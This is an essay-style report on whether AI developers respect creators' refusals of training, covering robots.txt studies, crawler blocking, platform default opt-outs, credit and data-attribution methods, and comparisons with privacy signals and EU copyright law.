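If a crawler ignores a website's refusal, the site can block it by not sending it any pages. Blocking was already common in October 2024, when Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites, first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. At least 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites had also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so counting robots.txt files misses most of this blocking.

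Blocking works best against crawlers that identify themselves accurately, which are often the ones that would have obeyed anyway. Sites can try to recognise the rest by their behaviour, but Toshit Panigrahi, TollBit's chief executive, thinks AI companies have the advantage. He told Digiday that cost and speed limit most sites to one security provider, while AI companies can switch between dozens of scraping tools.

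Site operators who use a provider's AI blocker have to trust its list of crawlers. When Liu and colleagues tested Cloudflare's one-click AI blocker, it stopped 17 AI crawlers, but Cloudflare didn't publish which ones. The blocker couldn't stop Google from training on a site's pages, because Google collects them with the same crawler it uses for search. Of 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting the researchers could determine, only 107 had turned the blocker on.

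Cloudflare has since made more of the decisions itself. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. A year later it announced narrower defaults for sites that join from 15 September 2026. According to PPC Land, these block training crawlers and live fetchers on pages with advertisements but admit search crawlers. An operator who does nothing therefore refuses training on those pages, as under an opt-in rule. The new defaults don't protect an illustrator's portfolio without advertisements or an older site that never changed its settings.

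Under the 2026 policy, customers who block training will also block Googlebot, which crawls for both search and training, unless they make an exception. Cloudflare wants companies such as Google to run separate crawlers. Few publishers can risk blocking Googlebot to push for this, because doing so would probably hurt them long before it hurt Google. In late 2025, Google sent the publishers in TollBit's data about 678 visitors for every one that came from an AI application.

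Refusing AI crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic even if it still allows Google's crawler. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who refused AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, PPC Land reports. Each publisher bears its own loss, while any improvement in developers' behaviour benefits every publisher. This gives each publisher a reason to leave punishment to others, as Italian chefs also had.

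Cloudflare can partly solve this problem because it handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. A crawler that misuses its signals can lose its "verified" status, which would affect its access to many sites at once. Cloudflare calls this "a deterrent with teeth." This resembles Bendor and Swistak's stable rule, in which someone who cheats one member becomes everybody's foe. But Cloudflare, rather than the makers, decides who counts as a foe, and it sells services to the websites and can change its policy whenever it likes.

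### Payment, licences and publicity

Sites can also charge crawlers for access. TollBit sends crawlers to a payment page with a price set by the publisher. According to TollBit, crawlers reached these pages about 360% more often in the second quarter of 2025 than in the first, though this counts demands for payment, not payments made. Cloudflare started testing a charge for each crawl in July 2025. A year later, PPC Land reports, Cloudflare was moving towards paying publishers when AI companies used their content in an answer. Both systems depend on good blocking, because a crawler that gets in undetected can avoid paying.

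Large publishers can bargain over a licence instead, and some appear to use robots.txt as part of the negotiation. Liu and colleagues noticed that a few popular sites had removed their robots.txt refusals, probably after signing deals with AI companies. In July 2026, *TIME* and the *Wall Street Journal*, which both have agreements with OpenAI, allowed its crawlers. But *robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, lists *USA Today* as blocking Meta's crawlers despite a reported relationship with Meta, and *El País* as blocking Perplexity's crawler although its owner has a partnership with Perplexity. A publisher may supply the content by another route, or its contract may cover only some of it.

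AI licensing deals pay publishers but don't necessarily bring them readers. Digiday reports that among sites with such deals, the click-through rate from AI tools fell from 8.8% at the start of 2025 to 1.33% at the end. If publishers signed in the hope of more visitors, they now have less to lose by leaving the deals.

Public exposure costs makers less than any of this, but its results have been mixed. In June 2024 *Wired* reported that Perplexity had probably bypassed websites' refusals, and *Forbes* accused the company of plagiarism, according to MediaPost's *AI Firms Are Getting Around Web Protocol That Lets Publishers Block Scraping*. Perplexity started sharing advertising revenue with some publishers later that year, though it may have planned to do so anyway. It still says its live fetcher generally ignores robots.txt. ByteDance's crawler, Bytespider, ignored refusals in Liu and colleagues'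 test in 2024 and 2025 and again in TollBit's data for 2026, so publicity has not obviously changed the company's behaviour.

OpenAI's new wording in December 2025 points to another weakness of exposure. Before the change, critics could accuse the company of breaking its word when ChatGPT-User fetched a page whose site had refused access. Now they have to argue that OpenAI should follow a rule it no longer accepts.

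### Making pictures less useful for training

Artists can make a picture less useful to a model by altering it before they post it, which doesn't depend on catching anyone. UC San Diego's *How Can Visual Artists Protect Their Work from AI Crawlers?* mentions Glaze, a tool for doing this developed at the University of Chicago by researchers who also worked on Liu and colleagues' study. Blocking and exposure are meant to raise p or s in the inequality. Altering a picture instead lowers g, the gain from copying, so it can work against a scraper that hides its identity. The alteration also usually remains in copies that other people make.

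A tool that alters pictures can't protect those an artist posted before using it. Developers may also find ways to remove the alteration, and the artist can't update copies that have already spread. Fiction writers have no close equivalent, because readers would notice altered words.

### Which makers have leverage?

News publishers have the strongest position because, like chefs, they keep producing something new that they can withhold. They can also afford to check their logs and pay for blocking, and they can complain in public. But their leverage comes mainly from AI companies' demand for current reporting to use in live answers. On national news sites, TollBit counted almost five live fetches for every request from a training crawler. A publisher can use this leverage to bargain over training, but only with a company that wants its current reporting and can't get the same facts elsewhere.

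A novelist whose book is already in a dataset has much less to withhold. She could still join a campaign against a named company, and well-known writers can attract a lot of attention. But its organizers first need to know what the company trained on.

Individual illustrators depend heavily on the operator of the website that hosts their work to block crawlers. Liu and colleagues found that two portfolio services, ArtStation and Carbonmade, made all automated visitors pass a test before they could see the pages. An illustrator on either service gets some protection even if she doesn't know what a crawler is. On a service that doesn't block crawlers, she may be unable to block them herself, and she could lose clients if she moves her portfolio elsewhere.

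## Whose decision does a signal express?

Developers have the most reason to respect a refusal when it comes from the person who made the work. But a website's operator controls its robots.txt file, and the company that supplies the site's software often writes it. A developer that obeys the file may therefore be following the wishes of a company that never asked the creators. The absence of a refusal doesn't show that the creators agree to training either.

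### The rise in refusals

Few sites refused AI crawlers before mid-2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains behind three large text datasets. In mid-2023, about 1% of the text came from sites that completely refused at least one of the crawlers tracked in the study. By April 2024 the share was 5% to 7%. For text from the largest domains, the share rose within a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%.

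Later studies also found that popular sites refuse AI crawlers more often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites refused GPTBot completely in September 2025, compared with 25.2% of the top thousand. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% four months later, and then more slowly to nearly 60% by May 2025.

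Some of these refusals were clearly deliberate. In July 2024, a month after reports that Perplexity had bypassed robots.txt, 26 reputable news sites that had given Perplexity's crawler partial access changed their robots.txt files to refuse it completely. One company may own several of these sites, so there may have been fewer than 26 separate decisions.

Site operators who want to refuse don't always manage to say so. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic doesn't recognise as its crawlers, but didn't refuse its crawler ClaudeBot. Terms of service restricted crawling for about 45% of the text in C4, one of the three datasets, while robots.txt restricted about 5%.

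### Delegated consent

To investigate who had written the refusals, Lawenda (2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*) crawled every domain on lists drawn mainly from recent Common Crawl data for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. Of the 3,445,751 sites that responded, 45,837 (about 1.3%) opted out of AI training. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

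Lawenda then compared the files with templates that platforms and hosting companies supply to their customers. Defaults set by these companies accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Almost all the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Unless a shop's owner changes the setting, Shoptet's software adds a line that allows search and refuses AI training. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%.

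Refusals are common where the platform switches them on and rare where the owner has to:

| Service | Who switches the refusal on | Share of its sites that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | The platform | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech shops | The platform | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The site's owner | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace | The site's owner | 0.19% |

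Lawenda uses the term "delegated consent" for a signal that a platform or other intermediary sets on behalf of its users. The term somewhat overstates the users' role, because people who delegate a decision usually know they have done so. Nobody has surveyed Shoptet's customers on whether they know about the setting.

Lawenda does not claim that the defaults caused the differences. The study identifies a site's platform from the same robots.txt file that contains the refusal, so it counts a shop that replaced the file as having no platform, which probably exaggerates the effect of platforms. Lawenda also formed the hypotheses after a first look at the data. Platforms account statistically for 84% to 90% of the difference between German sites and Czech and Slovak sites, but five countries are too few to separate the effect of national law from other factors. Still, the timing makes a causal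 explanation plausible. Of 25 Shoptet shops whose old files Lawenda checked, 23 acquired the same line between early August and mid-September 2026, which is unlikely to have happened if each shopkeeper chose the wording independently.

The high Slovak figure applies only to sites on the Common Crawl list. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely gets onto the list. Lawenda corrected for this with a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains. In that sample, 4.30% of reachable sites opted out, compared with 2.94% on the list, and platform defaults accounted for only 30% of the opt-outs. Another 47% came from files that each appeared on only one site. Even these were not all written by hand, since software seems to have generated 43% of such files on the five national lists.

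### What artists know and want

A count of robots.txt files can't show what makers want, so Liu and colleagues also surveyed 203 artists who share their work online. Two thirds considered themselves professionals, and 87% earned money from their art. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of this group said they would probably use it, although 77% did not trust AI companies to respect it.

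Of the 38 artists who had their own website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine said they had no control over what the file contained.

The survey probably overstates how strongly artists in general object. The researchers recruited through professional networks and asked participants to pass the survey on, and 83% of respondents had already tried to protect their work from AI, most of them by altering their pictures with Glaze. But artists who are already worried are likely to know more about robots.txt than other artists do, so ignorance of it may be even more common than the survey suggests.

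Liu and colleagues then checked 1,182 artists' websites listed by two American associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly, and none of the artists using it had done so. Squarespace offered a button for refusing AI crawlers, and 49 of the 293 artists using Squarespace (17%) had switched it on.

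The 17% is far below the 75% in the survey who said they would probably refuse, though the two groups were different people. It is also about ninety times the rate that Lawenda found among Squarespace sites in general, but this ratio is rough because the two studies covered different countries and years. The figures suggest that artists care much more about AI training than the average website owner does, and that most artists still leave the default alone.

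### Two readings of silence

A developer may argue that silence means consent, since site owners have had several years to object and a refusal takes two lines of text. For some sites this is probably right. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) examined the robots.txt files of 569 software and finance start-ups in October 2026 and found that 82.1% named no AI crawler and only 3.2% refused a training crawler. Start-ups want people to hear about their products, including from chatbots, and many employ programmers who could edit the file in a minute, so not knowing how to refuse is a less convincing explanation for their silence than for that of illustrators. However, Mehri and colleagues, who sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers, didn't ask the start-ups for their reasons.

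The other reading, which the survey of artists supports, is that makers who haven't refused don't know about the signal or can't change it. Longpre and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether a missing refusal implies consent.

Each reading is true of some people, and a developer can't tell from a missing line which applies. Suppose that 75 of every 100 illustrators would refuse training if asked, and that 17 have done so. Of the 83 who are silent, 58 object, so a developer that takes silence for consent is wrong about 70% of them. If only 10 of every 100 start-ups would refuse and 3 have done so, the developer is wrong about 7 of the remaining 97. Taking silence for consent is therefore a much more accurate rule for start-ups than for illustrators.

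Defaults that refuse training cause the opposite error. A shopkeeper might be happy for a model to learn about her garden furniture, but Shoptet's software refuses on her behalf. A developer that ignores the refusal can plausibly say that nobody made a decision. This weakens the norm for everyone, because a deliberate refusal can look identical to an automatic one.

Lawenda describes three ways a platform could design the setting. It could refuse by default and tell customers so, which protects the most sites. It could ask each customer during setup, which gives the best evidence of an informed choice. Or it could do nothing until a customer acts, which leaves the decision to owners, most of whom never make it. A norm would benefit most from the second design, since a developer could no longer attribute a refusal to the platform's software. Published totals of the answers would also show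 how many otherwise silent owners object, but they would cover only website owners.

### When the site's owner is not the author

Many creators publish on sites they don't own. The portfolio service Carbonmade refuses GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler in every customer's robots.txt, while ArtStation refused no AI crawlers in its file when Liu and colleagues checked. Neither service let artists change the file. Carbonmade's refusal reflects an illustrator's own choice about AI training only if she joined for that reason, rather than because she liked its page layouts, for example.

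Platforms can also withdraw a refusal. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed explicit restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to companies that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, including Stack Exchange, whose question-and-answer sites depend on volunteers. If Stack Exchange changes its file, it changes the signal on every volunteer's answers, including those of volunteers who would rather have kept the refusal. Rothman's worry that custom silences dissenters applies whether a platform adds a refusal or withdraws one.

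Acting for others can be legitimate, as when agents represent novelists, and it is easier to justify when the maker has agreed to it and can overrule the decision. Lawenda reports that in the photographer Robert Kneschke's appeal against LAION, a Hamburg court treated a picture agency's reservation of rights as the photographer's own because the agency was his contractual licensee. His further appeal was still pending in October 2026. A shop platform's preselected setting is further from such an agreement, and Lawenda considers its legal status unsettled.

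Pictures are particularly hard to connect with their makers' wishes. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, studied CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions taken from Common Crawl. They looked for objections in several places:

- An estimated 122 million of the images with English captions carried a copyright notice or a similar claim in the caption, the picture or the file's hidden data.
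- Between 9% and 13% of the images had a watermark, judging from a random sample of 955. Automatic detectors were unreliable on them.
- Among English-captioned images from the 50 largest domains, about 60% came from domains whose terms of service prohibited scraping. Most of these terms did not mention AI.

Nearly 90% of the copyright claims that Lee and colleagues found were in the files' hidden data and fewer than 10% were in the captions, so a developer that read only the captions would miss most of them. But a copyright notice or watermark mainly shows that somebody claims the picture, not whether that person would refuse AI training. A photographer might use a watermark only to stop people from reposting her pictures. Lee and colleagues favour opt-in, because developers then wouldn't have to guess.

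CommonPool also leaves out the address of the page where each picture appeared. The image file is often on a storage service such as Amazon's, and nobody can learn the photographer's wishes from that service's terms. In one small part of the dataset, about 314,000 images came from sites that completely refused Common Crawl's crawler by the time the researchers checked. The researchers suspect that the owners refused after Common Crawl had already visited. Anyone with the list can still download these pictures, because the download software doesn't use the crawler name that the sites refused.

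Developers can choose to apply later refusals to older data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model whose developers removed text from existing datasets if the website it came from had since refused AI crawlers. This respects the site owner's change of mind but doesn't help an author who disagrees with the owner.

### What refusals remove from training data

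If developers respect refusals, their models learn from a different mix of sources. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets, to compare reputable news sites with misinformation sites. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones refused at least one AI crawler completely. Popularity alone did not explain the gap. Misinformation sites may know less about crawlers, lack technical staff, or want AI models to repeat their claims.

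The gap nearly disappeared when the researchers requested pages under the name ClaudeBot. About a quarter of the sites in each group refused to send them. The robots.txt figures therefore make misinformation sites look somewhat more open than they are.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar pattern with ratings from the same organisation. They found that 55.4% of outlets with high factual accuracy refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those with low accuracy. They also compared the 2020 and 2025 versions of FineWeb, a dataset made from Common Crawl. The share of text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. They don't claim that refusals caused the rise, and the comparison starts three years before most sites began refusing. By another measure the data improved slightly, because an automatic grader rated a larger share of it as educational.

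Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect on models. From an educational version of FineWeb, they removed every page whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%, leaving less news and science and a larger share of personal blogs. Small models trained on the full and reduced datasets had almost identical average scores on ten tests of general knowledge, at 42.5% and 42.8% respectively. Removing another 1,158 news publishers made hardly any difference.

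The models trained on the reduced data did worse at resisting false claims and at using facts from tables and lists. In a related experiment, adding back data from medical publishers that had refused its use improved the models' medical knowledge. Fan and colleagues' models had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so the results may not apply to the largest developers' models.

Copying by other websites helps explain why refusals made so little difference. In the full dataset, 0.354% of documents shared a run of fifty words with the *New York Times*. After the researchers removed the sites that refused, 0.267% still did, largely because other sites had republished the newspaper's articles.

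These results suggest that g, the gain from ignoring refusals in the inequality g < p × s, is small for general text. That makes a norm of respecting refusals easier to keep, but it also means that most makers have little bargaining power to lose by staying silent. Medical publishers have more, since a developer that respects their refusals gives up knowledge it can't easily find elsewhere. Shoptet's default might also matter, because it covers thousands of Czech and Slovak shops, and developers have much less text in those languages to replace what they lose.

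## Can credit be given for training data?

French chefs expect credit even for recipes they have published, and fan writers treat it as essential. Neither group usually asks for payment. Creative Commons also let holders ask for credit in its first version of CC signals. A chef can simply name the colleague who invented a dish, but a model learns from billions of pages. Its developer could give credit in several ways:

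- publish a list or summary of the sources it trained on
- link to the pages that a chatbot fetched to answer a question
- search the training data for text that matches a particular output
- estimate how much each work influenced an output

### Lists of training sources

EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must disclose:

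- The name of each large public dataset. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that kind, such as text or images, that the developer used.
- The top 10% of the web domains the developer scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. A small company can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- Whether the developer has licensed any works, and whether they were text, images, audio or video. It doesn't have to name the licensors.
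- The amount of text, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more.

Developers don't have to list individual works. If an illustrator's drawings are on a large portfolio service, the list might name the service but not her. If she has her own small website, it will probably fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightholders, on request, whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary.

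In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for AI developers' public summaries of training content. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, and assessed five documents from other developers (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). By 7 August, five days after EU enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, had found 39 summaries (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab has since counted 80.

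The summaries contain little that would count as credit. In August the lab reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers named Common Crawl but not the edition they used, so a site's owner couldn't check whether it included her pages. Naming Common Crawl credits the organisation that compiled the data rather than the people who made it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names Common Crawl and describes the other public datasets only in general terms.

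The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, from A+ to F. Small developers of open models do best. Pleias received A+ for both, and the Swiss model Apertus received A and A+. GPT-6 Astra received C+ and D+, and Claude Fable 5.1 received C and D+. Large developers could therefore disclose a good deal more, though disclosure is easier for a developer that chose open data.

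A summary can get a high grade without crediting the people whose work was used. The image model Bria 3.2 received B+ and A partly because its developer trained it only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about licensed data. If a picture agency licensed a photographer's work to such a developer, the summary could receive a high grade without naming her.

### Links in AI search

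Credit is technically much easier to give for grounding than for training, because the software can record which pages it fetched. But a chatbot can attach a link to a claim that the page doesn't support. Researchers test for this by splitting answers into claims and checking each against its source. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, reports that Xu and colleagues judged about 11% of 98,020 claims insufficiently supported. The figure depends on the researchers retrieving the right page and judging it correctly. A wrong link may be worse for an author than no link, because it credits her with something she never wrote.

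Even an accurate link doesn't show how much a page contributed. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separately measures how often AI search services select a page and how much the page seems to shape the answer. One page might supply most of an answer while four others get equally prominent links for confirming a date. The links may also change when someone asks the same question again. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) says earlier studies of citation accuracy did not address this problem.

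The linked page may not be the original source either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular AI search engines cited AI-generated pages. In research summarised in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a detector labelled about 16% of 19,154 pages as AI-generated, though detectors make mistakes. If a website uses AI to rewrite a reporter's article and a chatbot links to the rewrite, the website gets the credit.

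Digiday's figures show that people rarely click on the links meant to bring readers to a publisher, even when the publisher has an AI licensing deal, so most links probably give an author little beyond the mention.

### Matching an output to training text

Links don't help when a model answers from what it learned in training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a US nonprofit, built a tool that searches the training data of its own OLMo models for the words in an answer. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

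1. The tool finds the longest runs of words in the answer that also appear, word for word, somewhere in the training data.
2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance, which favours long phrases and unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten training documents for each run.
4. It merges duplicates and ranks the documents by how closely they match the topic of the question and answer.

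The largest of these models was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. Ai2 sorted the text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words, so the tool can jump to a phrase instead of reading everything. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of 450 tokens. It keeps 23 runs of words from an answer of that length, so it could retrieve up to 230 documents before merging duplicates.

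Ai2 had an expert score the relevance of the results from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Ai2 later improved the settings, using GPT-4o as the judge. But a relevant document may not have influenced the answer, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer or as citations for it.

In one of their own examples, they asked a model for a Tolkien-style story, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. Bilbo says this line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, so the fan was probably quoting it. A rule that credited the matching document would have credited the fan instead of the screenwriters.

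Exact matching also misses reworded copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did. Each changed name breaks a long match into short pieces that many other programs contain. For the same reason, exact matching would miss a stolen joke that had been reworded.

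A developer could offer a similar tool for any model whose full training data it holds, but outsiders can't build one if the data is secret.

### Estimating influence

Influence estimation tries to measure whether a text actually affected an output. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines the goal as estimating how an output would change if someone removed a training example or gave it a different weight. For removal, this is

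influence = S(with the work) − S(without the work)

where S is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the output.

The obvious way to measure a work's contribution is to train the model again without it and compare the results. If each training run cost $1 million, testing 1,000 novels one at a time would cost $1 billion. The comparison would also be noisy. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so two runs on identical data produce slightly different models. If chance typically moves the probability of an output by 1% and a novel moves it by 0.001%, researchers would have to average millions of runs to detect the novel's effect.

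Influence functions avoid retraining by starting from the finished model and estimating how its parameters would have differed without the work. In a standard form,

influence ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ h

where n is the number of training examples, g is the direction in which the parameters would move to make the output more likely, and h is the direction that would make the work more likely. A work scores highly if the two directions agree. H adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data resists movement in each direction. It is a table with an entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with a billion parameters would need a billion billion entries.

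Researchers therefore approximate H or compress the directions into fewer numbers. Even so, in 2025 Liu, Blanton and colleagues called influence functions intractable for trillion-token training data, so they matched words instead.

The error is hard to measure. A common test trains new models on random parts of the data and checks whether the estimates predict their outputs, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* warns that the randomness of training also affects this test. A method can pass without being better at finding the right documents. The paper's own benchmark instead uses models trained on invented facts, so only the documents stating a fact could be its source. Such a clean test is rarely possible with published novels and news stories.

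Different methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. In a dispute over credit, a developer might pick a method that gives a novelist a low score, while her lawyer might pick one that gives her a high score.

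### One novel in 15 trillion tokens

Even a perfect method would usually give the novelist a tiny share. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 115 million of a training set of 15 trillion tokens. If every token mattered equally, the full credits for each answer would list the equivalent of 115 million novels. If the developer charged $1 per answer and gave all of it to the makers of the training data, the novelist would earn her first cent after about 1.15 million answers.

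Some training texts affect an output more than others, so an answer about whaling probably depends more on books about whaling than on cookbooks. But a routine email or meeting summary relies on grammar and common phrases that appear in millions of texts. Removing any one of those texts would hardly change the output, so naming a novelist whose book was in the training data would tell the reader almost nothing.

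Crediting a work for a single output makes more sense when the output depends on that work much more than on others. This happens when the model reproduces a passage, closely imitates a book's plot or characters, or repeats a fact that only one document states.

Even then, copies can distort the calculation. If 500 websites quote the novel's opening page, removing the novel itself might not stop the model from reciting it. An influence estimate could then give the novel a score near zero, although the novelist wrote every word. A search for matching text would find the passage, but might return one of the websites instead of the novel.

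### What The Stack tried

Programmers are used to stating terms for reuse, because open-source code comes with a licence. In 2022 BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack, a dataset of code for training models. It gave programmers a way to see whether their code was included and to remove it. Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023), in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*, describe the main steps:

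- **Licence filter.** BigCode kept only code with permissive open-source licences. It says it left out licences with a clause requiring credit, because it could not guarantee that people using a model would credit the right programmer.
- **Search tool.** Programmers could use a website called "Am I in The Stack" to check for their own code.
- **Opt-out.** The owner of a code repository could ask for its removal, in two clicks if already logged in to GitHub, the site it came from.
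- **Credit tool.** People who generated code with BigCode's models could search the dataset for matches and see where they came from.

The licence filter was supposed to exclude code from programmers who had asked for credit, because BigCode couldn't promise it. The filter apparently missed some of these licences, since the dataset's terms still require users to honour credit requirements where they apply. The credit tool also depends on a programmer taking the trouble to check code that already works.

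By the time BigCode prepared the data for its StarCoder model, 44 people had opted out, and BigCode removed their repositories. Their reasons included a preference for opt-in, a belief that unpaid use was unfair, and embarrassment about the quality of their code. BigCode members also held interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023. Most felt neutral or positive about training on their permissively licensed code, and nobody interviewed wanted to opt out, though they liked having the choice. The participants came largely from groups that promote open research and data, so they were probably more favourable than programmers in general. The low number of opt-outs is hard to interpret because many programmers may never have heard of The Stack.

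Removing code from The Stack did little about copies already in use. According to *The Stack* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset, BigCode excludes opted-out code from the next release and later ones. People had downloaded the dataset 50,200 times by May 2023. The terms require them to update to the newest usable version, but this works only if they comply. StarCoder was trained on a release that reflected requests received by February 2023, so later opt-outs didn't affect that model. Open-source licences also let other people copy code into their own repositories, and an opt-out by the original author doesn't remove those copies.

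### Is credit easier to sustain than consent?

A rule requiring credit is less demanding than one requiring consent, because a developer can name an author and still train on her book. The developer therefore gains less by breaking the credit rule, which makes g smaller in the inequality g < p × s. A developer can also credit people who haven't stated a preference. It can list the website of someone who has never heard of robots.txt, even though it can't know whether she consents.

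However, naming a source can create legal risk. A list that includes a pirate library is useful evidence for any author who wants to sue, and Orr (2026) writes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have encouraged developers to be secretive. Developers may therefore have a much stronger reason to leave out a name than the effort of typing it.

A missing credit is also harder to detect than a crawler that ignores instructions. If an author's name is absent from a list, she can't tell whether the developer left it out or never used her work. Orr notes that copyright holders can't tell from OpenAI's disclosure under a similar California law whether their work was included.

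Creators may also value this kind of credit less than chefs value theirs. A chef gains standing among colleagues who know his cooking, but one line in a list of a million websites is unlikely to bring a novelist readers or respect. If she objects to training itself, credit doesn't resolve her objection, and a developer might offer it because that is easier than asking her permission.

A narrower norm has better prospects. It would require linking to the pages used in an answer and naming the author when a model reproduces or closely imitates a work. Readers can check a link, and an author who recognises her own passage can complain in public, so p is much higher than it is for a list of training sources. The norm would help a food writer whose recipe a chatbot has just fetched, but it would rarely help an illustrator whose drawings are among billions of training images, because few outputs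 resemble any one drawing closely enough.

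## Do norms need law behind them?

Web browsers have offered two signals that let people ask companies not to track them or sell their data. Companies were free to ignore the first, Do Not Track, but California law requires many of them to obey the second, Global Privacy Control. Comparing the two comes close to an experiment on whether a machine-readable refusal works without legal force.

### Two privacy signals

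Do Not Track was a short signal that a browser sent with every page request. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed the idea in 2010, Firefox added the setting in 2011, and the other main browsers followed. In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, a US trade group, promised that its members would honour the signal. A few months later Microsoft announced that it would turn the signal on by default in Internet Explorer. The alliance responded that a default was not a user's choice and that its members could ignore a signal set that way.

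Most advertisers never changed what they collected. The World Wide Web Consortium closed its working group on the Do Not Track standard in 2019, after more than seven years, because too few companies had adopted it. But about a quarter of US adults said in a 2018 survey by the search engine DuckDuckGo that they had turned the signal on. California passed a law about Do Not Track in 2013, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded, so a company could comply by saying that it ignored the signal.

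Lawenda concludes from such cases that a signal's effect depends on whether its recipients accept it as the user's choice. Shoptet's default refusal of AI training is open to the objection advertisers made to Microsoft, that a default setting isn't the user's choice. But advertisers also had a lot of money at stake, and might have found another reason to ignore the signal if Microsoft hadn't turned it on by default.

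A group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organisations launched Global Privacy Control in 2020. It is technically very similar to Do Not Track, but California residents already had a legal right to stop businesses from selling their data, and the state's regulations treat the signal as a way to use that right. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which the state accused it of ignoring the signal, among other things. The retailer Tractor Supply paid $1.35 million in a similar case in 2025.

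The legal requirement has not produced full compliance. In September 2025, regulators in California, Colorado and Connecticut began a joint investigation of businesses that appeared to ignore the signal. Adoption has also depended on browser makers. When California passed a law in October 2025 requiring browsers to offer the setting from January 2027, Firefox and Brave already offered it, but Chrome, Safari and Edge did not have it built in.

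The comparison suggests that legal force can make companies obey a kind of signal they would otherwise ignore, but it applies only partly to AI training. An investigator can switch on Global Privacy Control, open a shop's website and watch whether the page still sends data to advertisers, but nobody can test from outside whether a developer trained on a particular page. Californians also had the underlying right before they had the signal, whereas a US illustrator has no established right to refuse training. A US law that made robots.txt binding would have to create that right, as the EU has already done.

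### The EU's opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining. The directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis that generates information such as patterns and trends. Under Article 4(3), the permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the right to mine the work "in an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for online material. A separate exception in Article 3 covers scientific research and has no opt-out, so an illustrator can refuse a commercial developer but not a university.

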